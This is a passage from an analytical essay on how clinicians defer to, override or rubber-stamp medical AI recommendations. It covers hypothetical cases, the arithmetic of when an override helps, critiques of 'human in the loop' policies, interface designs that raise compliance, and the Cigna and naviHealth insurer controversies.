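Dr Dahl can explain a decision to the patient as long as she is honest about where the answer came from. After accepting the flag, she may be tempted to look at the image again, find a slightly irregular edge, and offer that as the reason, but the edge would have played no part in the decision. A patient can also reasonably trust a doctor who says "I went with the software here, because it is better at this than I am". Dr Costa's signature, however, implies a review that never took place, and a patient who found out would have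 reason to trust her less.

The third premise is therefore true of Dr Costa whichever reason R stands for. For Dr Dahl, it is false if R is trust and mostly false if R is answerability. If R is the patient's values, it is true unless she defers to the machine only about the facts.

### Dr Parker and the blood clot

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use a case they devised with the help of clinical experts to compare three policies for clinicians who disagree with their software. One policy, Dr Dahl's, is to side with the software.

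A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut before. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries. Acute pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of untreated patients, and doctors usually prescribe anticoagulants, or blood thinners. But these drugs can cause major bleeding, and a clot this small may not need treatment, especially in a patient who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

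In a hypothetical case, a hospital has used a program called PE-TER for more than five years, and its treatment recommendations are about as good as those of clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a patient, while Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

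A clinician could defer to the machine. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a mild version of this view to Grote and Berens (2020), who imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm classifying the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought that deferring would seem reasonable because the algorithm had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch assume that the AI is superior and hold that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will agree with it. They allow that her experience may sometimes excuse disagreeing, though she would have to justify it.

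Bjerring and Busch think that a doctor who defers for good epistemic reasons will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine, and they present this as a problem, so it is a little misleading to call them defenders of deference. Their position is close to the argument at the start of this section, with the patient's understanding and values as R.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. PE-TER and Dr Parker also have different evidence. The program can compare this patient with many others, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is coping and hear what they are afraid of. At one point Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER as comparing the patient with people who were stable and otherwise healthy. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so if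 Dr Parker knew about that comparison, she would have a concrete reason to doubt the recommendation.

Alternatively, she could overrule the program. Pozzi and colleagues find this approach in many guidelines that insist humans be able to override AI, including those of the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization. They admit that these guidelines don't tell clinicians to overrule the AI every time, but object that the guidelines don't say when overruling is appropriate, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms may reject good advice. To illustrate the danger, they cite the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar accidents with medical AI are largely undocumented, which may be because nobody has looked for them.

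The third option is a second human opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the first physician's initial diagnosis. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI cannot do. An advantage of the rule here is that it applies only if the physician has reached her own diagnosis, so Dr Costa would never trigger it.

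Dr Parker may not have time for a second opinion, because treatment for an embolism has to start promptly to be effective. The second doctor might suggest yet another treatment. The rule also doesn't cover cases in which the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". The endocrinologist who took the 200-scan test in the previous section initially disagreed with the software on 70 scans, so a second doctor would have had to look at more than a third of the 200. She and the software were both wrong on another 10 scans, which the second doctor would not have seen.

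Pozzi and colleagues reject all three approaches as general rules, though they accept that each is sometimes right. They think it is a mistake to ask who has the authority to settle a disagreement. Under the definition they use, an authority's word gives you a reason to disregard your other evidence. They don't want a doctor to treat either PE-TER's output or her own first opinion that way.

Dr Parker should instead find out why she and the program disagree. Their recommendations may be based on different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or be meant to avoid different harms. In this case, PE-TER's may guard against a dangerous clot and hers against a dangerous bleed, so both are cautious. She could repeat a test, look for more evidence or refer the patient to another specialist. She could also settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which is less than PE-TER recommended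 and more than she first intended. Pozzi and colleagues think that the disagreement also gives her a duty to be open with the patient about the clot and the choice.

This is a better description of good practice than the other three, and it fits the patient's values particularly well. But some of the same objections apply. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the override guidelines for leaving too much to the doctor's discretion, and then conclude that medicine shouldn't have a standard protocol for disagreements. An emergency doctor with six patients waiting still needs to know what to do when she can't investigate. They also object that a second opinion takes time, but so does gathering more evidence.

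A compromise is also not always safer than either extreme. A short course of anticoagulants could put the patient at some risk of bleeding and still protect them too little against the clot. In the sepsis experiment, clinicians limited the damage from poor advice by moving only part of the way towards it. If the advice had been excellent, doing the same would have lost some of the benefit.

Pozzi and colleagues' view is also less convincing for questions with a definite answer. The patient's values don't affect whether a nodule is cancer, for example. They accept that an AI's output can sometimes stand alone, as when software looks for diabetic eye disease in an image, but they regard such cases as exceptions. In those cases, a hospital can compare how often clinicians and the software are right.

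### A thousand cases

Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and each case has two possible answers, such as "biopsy" and "no biopsy". A clinician reviews every output. Because there are only two options, each time she overrides the software she either corrects an error or introduces one.

| What the clinician does | Right outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | Right decisions | Outputs followed |
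|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 6% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones | 54 | 40 | 886 | 90.6% |
| Halves all her overrides | 27 | 20 | 893 | 95.3% |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| Overrides 2% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones | 18 | 40 | 922 | 94.2% |

The clinician in the first row can tell right outputs from wrong ones: she is nearly seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Her review still does harm because there are nine times as many right outputs, so she overrides more right outputs than wrong ones.

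The earlier condition for review to reduce errors can be rearranged to show how selective she has to be. If the software is right with probability *p*, and *c* and *s* are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that she overrides, her review helps only if

*c*/*s* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

At 90% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 9. It is 6.7 in the first row of the table and 20 in the last. The physicians who answered dermatology questions with CORA had a ratio of a little over 3 and needed more than 7. At 99% accuracy, a clinician who still catches 40% of the errors must override fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs.

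All errors count as equally bad in the example. Suppose instead that the 40 errors the first clinician corrects are missed cancers and the 54 she introduces are needless biopsies. Her review is then worth having if a missed cancer is more than 1.35 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and most people would say it is far worse than that. If she instead prevented 40 needless biopsies and cancelled 54 that would have found cancer, her review would be much more harmful than it appears from the table.

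Suppose a hospital manager sees only the first row and the last column. She makes overrides more troublesome, and the clinician makes half as many. If the pressure cuts good and bad overrides by the same proportion, seven more patients get the right decision, and another seven do if she keeps going until the overrides stop. She has no reason to stop sooner, because when a fraction *k* of the original overrides remains, the number of right decisions is 900 − 14*k*, which is highest when *k* is zero.

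If the same manager put the same pressure on the clinician in the last row, the number of right decisions would be 900 + 22*k*, which would fall with every step. The manager couldn't use compliance rates to tell the two cases apart, since the clinician who gets 922 right follows the software slightly less often than the one who gets 893 right.

### The dilemma for the hospital

If the hospital leaves the first clinician alone, 14 in every 1,000 patients get a wrong decision that the software alone would have got right. If the hospital presses her to comply until she never overrides the software, those patients do better, but she is now in the same position as Dr Costa. She no longer has reasons of her own to give, and she no longer fits the decision to the patient. The pressure makes decisions more accurate, but it also removes the reason for having her there, while the hospital still pays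 for her.

The hospital could escape this problem by admitting that the software decides. Someone persuaded by London's argument about accuracy should probably prefer this, since patients would at least know how decisions were made, and the clinician could spend her time on something useful. But the law may forbid it, and anyone who wants a human to be answerable would object. The hospital could also try to move its clinicians from the first row to the last. That would be best for everyone, but clinicians would have to get much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and telling them to override less won't achieve that.

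The dilemma is less severe for a clinician like Dr Dahl, who follows the software because she has good grounds to think it is better than she is. She may override it as rarely as Dr Costa does, but no one pushed her into deferring, and she would stop if those grounds no longer held.

So a low override rate does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Suppose the software gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, and a clinician overrides 40% of its wrong outputs and 0.2% of its right ones. She makes about six overrides, four of them correct, which raises the number of right decisions to about 992. She agrees with the software 99.4% of the time and is still doing her job. Yet she has about a 30% chance of overriding nothing in any run of 200 cases, so over a short period her log could look exactly like Dr Costa's.

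Being unable to override is different. Imagine a doctor whose reject button doesn't work, though she has never noticed because she has agreed with every output so far. She reached her own view each time, so she can answer for all of those decisions. But the first time she doubts an output, she won't be able to reject it, and neither she nor the patient knows when that will be. A doctor who expects to lose her job if she overrides is in nearly the same position, except that she knows it, and she may gradually stop forming views she can't act on.

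### What the critics propose

Critics of human oversight have warned that clinicians and officials can't do what these policies expect of them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies prescribe, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The second is that the policies make it seem safe to adopt a faulty algorithm and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green studied government, but Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter gave doctors a similar warning in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) compared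 the arrangement to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper.

In a 2026 critique in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The requirement assumes that a doctor already at the limits of her time and attention can care for patients and also reliably correct a complex system. They also point out that regulation is patchy. Radiology software usually counts as a medical device, but the risk scores that hospitals often build for their emergency departments and the general-purpose language models that have spread into primary care are often unregulated. The clinician may be the only person who checks these tools.

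Abulibdeh and colleagues, in the Lancet, agree that clinicians lack the time to question outputs properly, but they also raise a problem that more time wouldn't solve. According to the summary that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted on HIFA, a global health forum, they argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an enormous scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss some of the harm. Suppose that software misses 5% of cancers in most patients and 10% in poor women from one minority. A doctor could review each of her own patients' scans with perfect care and never discover the difference, because it appears only when someone compares the groups.

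Abulibdeh and colleagues also object that oversight by constantly available clinicians is unrealistic in many poorer countries and might increase risk there. They want clinicians to treat AI as one input to a deliberation, communities to have authority to suspend harmful systems, and the institutions that design and deploy these systems to bear more of the liability.

The third critique is a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises it, human judgement protects patients only under four conditions:

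- **knowledge** of the system;
- **time** to assess its outputs;
- **authority** to challenge its recommendations;
- **practical ability to intervene**.

The hospital has to build these conditions into its work from the day it buys a system to the day it retires it, instead of relying on individual clinicians to stay vigilant. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that the clinician must be able to keep working safely when the system is unavailable.

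Dr Costa lacks one of the four. If a proper look at a scan takes three minutes, 200 scans take ten hours, and she doesn't have ten hours. The doctor with the broken button lacks the ability to intervene. A doctor who expects to lose her job lacks authority, even if the hospital's policy grants it to her in writing. Pressure to comply generally works by taking away one of the four, so it tends to defeat the requirement even when it improves accuracy.

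The four conditions are still not enough. They describe what a clinician could do, but the third premise of the argument is about what she does, and a doctor who met all four could still approve everything out of habit. The conditions are also mainly about safety, so a clinician could meet them all without ever asking the patient what he wants.

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, fills some of this second gap by involving patients, who should know what the AI is doing in their care and be able to question its recommendation and ask for a human review. Yu accepts that this can't work in the same way in an emergency or for an unconscious patient, and notes that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. A patient who asks for a second look would at least give Dr Costa a reason to take one, but the patients least able to ask may be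 those for whom the software works least well.

According to Michigan Law, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price argues that clinicians are often unavailable as overseers, ineffective, or both. They are likely to be least available in village clinics, where accurate software could help most. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight rather than repair it, as other critics want. Clinicians would have limited, defined tasks for now, and eventually developers would have to show that their systems work safely without constant supervision.

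Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight will work, then submit both to public review. He doesn't suggest simply removing the humans. His proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the algorithm. At present a hospital can usually say that a doctor reviews every output without showing that her review helps, and the arithmetic above shows that it may not.

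### The case for keeping an imperfect reviewer

The best defence of the clinician in the first row, who turns 900 right answers into 886, is that the software won't always get 900 right. A faulty update or a new scanner could suddenly make it much worse. If it gets only 500 of 1,000 cases right in a bad month and her override rates stay the same, she corrects 200 errors and introduces 30, a gain of 170. Over the years, such gains outweigh her usual loss of 14 if more than about one month in 13 is bad. Few hospitals would keep software that failed so often, but the estimate leaves out her most useful contribution, which is to protect patients she will never see by having the system switched off once she notices that something is wrong.

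She may also be good at catching the errors that matter most. A clinician who can't tell a borderline nodule from a harmless one may still notice that the software has analysed the wrong patient's scan or recommended a drug the patient is allergic to. A count of errors gives these mistakes the same weight as a needless biopsy.

Keeping the clinician has benefits unrelated to errors. The patient can question her, and she might change her mind. If a hospital finds her reviews inadequate, it can give her more time or better information, whereas a hospital that has got rid of its reviewers may struggle to find new ones with the necessary skill. Patients also want her there. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. They presumably had in mind a doctor who really looks, and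 the survey doesn't show whether oversight works.

For that reason the defence doesn't apply to Dr Costa. In a bad month she would approve the 500 wrong outputs as quickly as she approved the others. She might eventually notice that the software was flagging nearly everyone, but a simple automatic count of flags would show this sooner.

Even when a reviewer does look, the defence depends on how the hospital uses the rest of its money and attention. Green's worry about false security applies if managers test the software less thoroughly because a doctor will check the outputs anyway. The doctor's review could then leave patients worse off than no review at all. An imperfect reviewer is worth keeping as an extra safeguard if the hospital tests and monitors its software as carefully as it would without one.

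## Which design and management choices make clinicians comply?

A hospital manager who thinks her doctors override good software too often can change what they see, such as the confidence displayed beside a recommendation or which option is ticked by default. She can also make disagreeing harder by adding forms, approvals or targets, or by speeding up the schedule. Many of these measures raise compliance, but some raise it as much when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

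### Displaying more confidence than the software has

Software often displays a number such as "85% confident" beside its answer. If the software is well calibrated, about 85% of the answers with that number are right. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked whether people would make better decisions if the number was deliberately wrong. They suspected that people are bad at using probabilities, so an accurate number might not influence them as much as it should.

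They first collected data on how people use advice. Members of the public answered two-choice questions, such as whether an online comment was sarcastic, by sliding a marker towards one choice. Participants then saw advice on the same scale and could move their marker. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time. It was presented as an AI's advice but was really the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants changed their response about half the time.

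Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model a person's response in two stages. In the first, the person either ignores the advice or reacts to it. In the second, a person who reacts moves her answer by some amount. If *r* is her first answer and *a* is the advice as displayed, her final answer is

- *r*, with probability 1 − *P*(*a*, *r*);
- *M*(*a*, *r*), with probability *P*(*a*, *r*).

They trained one small neural network to estimate *P*, the chance that she reacts, and another to estimate *M*, her answer if she does. They then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve the simulated people's final answers. If the system's real confidence in its answer is *p*, with log-odds *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the screen shows

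displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*L* + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the number equals the real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes, and answers with higher real confidence still get higher numbers.

New participants then saw either the unmodified numbers or the modified ones. The modified numbers improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. On two tasks repeated in the UK, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the modified numbers. The gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate.

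This suggests that the method worked because the advice was usually more accurate than the participants, so almost any push towards it would help on average. The method also pushed participants towards wrong advice, and the model predicted that people would react most often to advice that was confidently wrong. A specialist who is as accurate as her software might gain nothing from the method.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their system can mislead the user, and they say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts such as clinicians, or study how people adapt over time. A doctor who used the tool for a year might notice that too many of its "96%" answers were wrong and stop believing the numbers. Warning her at the start might not help. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that participants who were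 told a system was miscalibrated trusted it less and relied on it too little, and their decisions were no better.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested a worse kind of miscalibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The suggestions came from a script that was right on exactly half the puzzles. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, with high confidence for a right suggestion and low confidence for a wrong one. Seven had the reverse, and five had medium labels.

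Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated. Miscalibrated labels made people follow more wrong advice and reject more right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the ratio of rejecting the advice to accepting it was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones.

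The two studies tested different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the numbers without changing which answers looked most certain, whereas Fregosi and colleagues' miscalibrated labels made wrong answers look certain and right ones look doubtful. Something similar could happen in a hospital if software gives its highest confidence scores to images from one scanner but often misreads them. Neither study tested clinicians. Fregosi and colleagues also used different puzzles for the two kinds of label, so the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

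Displayed confidence may matter less when people have other information to judge an answer by. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with a computer's help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

### Explaining the recommendation

Designers often add explanations to the software's advice, hoping clinicians will accept good reasons and notice bad ones. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that explanations can at least increase acceptance. They asked 28 healthcare providers, most of them nurses, to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, then showed them the software's prediction and asked them to estimate again. Each participant did this for two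 similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with the prediction and the past diagnoses that had influenced it.

The main measure was the weight of advice,

weight = |*F* − *I*| / |*A* − *I*|,

where *I* is the initial estimate, *F* the final one and *A* the advice. The advice here was always 100%, so a nurse who went from 40% to 70% moved halfway and scored 0.5. The median weight was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one.

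Participants moved their estimates further towards the software's prediction when it came with an explanation, even though many found the explanation unsatisfying. One doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process". They didn't report more trust in the software that gave explanations, or more confidence in their estimates. Every prediction was correct, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have moved them as far towards a wrong one.

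Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in a larger study, published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure with help from AI models. They had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had based its answer on. When the model was biased, the image highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning.

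The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with an explanation. That difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, so the explanations did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from bad advice.

More recent work also gives little reason to expect that explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

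In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on how much people said they relied on the AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, because participants in Panigutti and colleagues' study changed their estimates without reporting more trust.

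Language models can also cite sources, which a doctor can check. When Chanda and colleagues tested the dermatology system CORA, physicians' willingness to switch answers varied greatly with whether they thought the cited sources supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
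| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians adopted correct advice much more often when a source seemed to support the answer, but their resistance to wrong advice mostly disappeared. However, CORA was also more accurate when its answers seemed supported. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

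The study didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. A physician who already finds an answer plausible may judge its sources more favorably.

### One recommendation or several options

The software can also list several options instead of giving a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA assumed that people over-rely more on a single answer than on a list. The experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* gives some reason to doubt this.

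The researchers randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to receive one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician chose treatments for four to six complicated cases, one of them without advice. Five experts had already rated every possible choice, and the researchers counted how often physicians picked a top-rated one. The researchers expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians more room to reason.

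| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

Physicians who were given a single recommendation did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid. But no kind of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice.

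All three formats led some physicians to follow poor advice. Physicians shown a single recommendation shifted towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The share choosing a treatment one step away from the recommended one fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good, but tended to rise when it was poor.

Physicians who saw a list of treatments to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and showed no sign of telling good lists from poor ones. When the list gave treatments to avoid, poor lists included good treatments, and the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

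One explanation is that a list takes effort that a doctor could otherwise spend on the patient. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of the seven participants who wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, five had seen a single recommendation. These numbers are small, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases on which their software did badly. But in records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original clinicians had done. A list might work better for easier cases, but the experiment shows that offering more options doesn't necessarily make a doctor more independent.

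### Giving advice that allows for being ignored

The measures so far try to make a doctor accept the software's advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead take her habits as given and adjust the advice to them. They call a rule for what to do in each situation a policy, written π. The doctor's usual policy is π_base and the software's recommended policy is π_alg. The adherence level θ, between 0 and 1, is how often she follows the software. What actually happens to patients is then a mixture:

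π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base.

If *R* measures how well patients do under a policy, the designer should choose the π_alg that gives the highest *R*(π_eff). This may differ from the policy that would be best if the doctor always followed it.

For example, suppose a standard drug works for 80 of 100 patients. A new drug works for 90 if the doctor lowers the dose on the second day, but for only 40 if she doesn't. She normally prescribes the standard drug and doesn't usually lower doses. The best option is to prescribe the new drug and lower the dose on the second day.

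Suppose the software recommends exactly that, and the doctor follows each piece of advice with probability θ, independently of the other. The expected number of successes is

80(1 − θ) + θ[90θ + 40(1 − θ)] = 80 − 40θ + 50θ².

This is more than 80 only if θ is above 0.8. A doctor who follows 90% of the advice helps 84.5 patients on average, but one who follows 60% helps only 74, because she too often starts the new drug and then keeps the dose high. The best advice for her is to prescribe the standard drug, although the new drug would be better if she followed the whole plan.

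Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a similar example to prove that advice designed on the assumption that doctors will always follow it can lead to worse results than no advice, with no limit to how much worse. When a doctor follows only some of the advice, the results can also be better than either the doctor or the software would achieve alone, if each avoids some of the other's mistakes.

Adjusting the advice can raise the compliance rate without changing anyone's behaviour. If the software recommends the standard drug, the doctor in the example will comply every time, because she was going to prescribe it anyway. She may also wrongly conclude that the software rates it as the better drug.

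Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say they want better results, not more adherence for its own sake. They describe a study at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were likely to overrule the software. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice. Its model lets θ vary with the situation and the recommendation, and subtracts a penalty, β, for every piece of advice. The software then gives advice only where the expected gain over giving none is at least β. It therefore gives no advice when a doctor is already doing nearly as well as possible, or when she would probably ignore it.

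Both papers are mathematical, and neither tests its method on clinicians. A hospital would have to estimate θ for its own doctors, and the estimate could go out of date as they learned how good the software was.

### Defaults, order and a little control

A default takes effect when the doctor does nothing. In a 2016 study, Patel and colleagues examined a change to the University of Pennsylvania health system's electronic records that made the generic version of a drug the default unless the clinician ticked a box to refuse it. Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%. The change involved no AI, and the default suited nearly every patient. A biopsy order pre-filled by thyroid software would probably work the same way, but it would also appear when the software's flag was wrong.

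The timing of the advice also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings immediately, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. A manager could therefore increase compliance by showing the output immediately, but this would also increase compliance with the AI's errors.

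Giving people a little control over an algorithm's output can make them more willing to use it. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people forecasting students' test scores could choose to rely on a statistical model. In one experiment, about half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each forecast slightly. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite this work as evidence that people want some control over an algorithm's output.

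Thyroid software could likewise let the endocrinologist raise or lower its risk grade by one step. She might accept the tool more readily, and her small corrections might improve it. But if the software grades a harmless cyst as highly suspicious, she might use her judgement to lower the grade by one step and still be unable to prevent a biopsy.

### Forms, permission, targets and time

Managers often have evidence that overrides are costly. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides helped with newer products with growing sales, probably because the tool had little past data on them. A manager who discouraged every override would also lose the helpful ones.

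One way to discourage overrides is to make clinicians explain them. Meeker and colleagues tested this in a trial of antibiotic prescribing (JAMA, 2016). When doctors tried to prescribe an antibiotic for an infection that didn't need one, the software prompted them for a written justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits. It also fell in the control group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the form accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop. Because the software's advice was sound, the trial can't show what such a form does when the advice is wrong.

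Making an alert very difficult to override can increase compliance but also delay necessary treatment. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Although the combination is generally dangerous, the alert was wrong for those patients, and their doctors couldn't easily override it.

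Requiring a doctor to get a supervisor's permission before overriding a recommendation could cause the same problem. She has to find the supervisor and defend her decision, perhaps while the patient is waiting, whereas she can accept the recommendation without talking to anyone. Getting permission takes the same effort whether her objection is good or bad, so she may give up on a correct override if she isn't quite sure of it.

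An agreement target limits even a perfect reviewer. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital expects its doctors to agree with it 97% of the time. A doctor who could spot every error would want to override 100 outputs, but she could override only 30 and still meet the target. She would have to accept 70 errors or explain to her manager why she missed the target.

A softer version compares doctors with their colleagues. In another part of Meeker and colleagues' trial, doctors received regular emails on whether they were among the "top performers" at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. This reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 5 percentage points relative to the control group. Again, the doctors were competing to follow good advice. If a hospital ranked them by agreement with software, a doctor could rank first by accepting every result without looking at the scans.

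Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, with and without AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but when it did happen under pressure, the experts seemed to move further towards the wrong advice. The study was small and tested only short-term pressure, so it can't show the effect of a sustained workload, such as a hospital giving a doctor 200 scans every day.

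### Cigna and naviHealth

Some of the best-known reports of such pressure concern American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at Cigna called PxDx. It compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered a test or procedure acceptable, and flagged those that didn't match. Company doctors could then reject the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the report, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

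A batch button combines a default with time pressure. The software has already proposed the answer, and a doctor who wants to question one claim must remove it from the batch and open the file. Even if most of the flags were correct, she could hardly have found the exceptions in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and uses simple sorting technology, not AI. It also said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. A patient can still end up with the bill, however. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of one case but let other claims go ahead.

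NaviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, a case manager could still extend one patient's stay, but only by shortening another's. Either way, she would have a reason to follow the estimate that was unrelated to the patient's recovery.

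UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, claiming that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. That figure isn't the program's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed.

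Neither the California nor the Minnesota ruling decided whether the patients' allegations were true. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rely partly on statements in plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore have an interest in showing that these people did little more than confirm the program's estimate.

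## Who answers when a clinician follows or overrides the machine?

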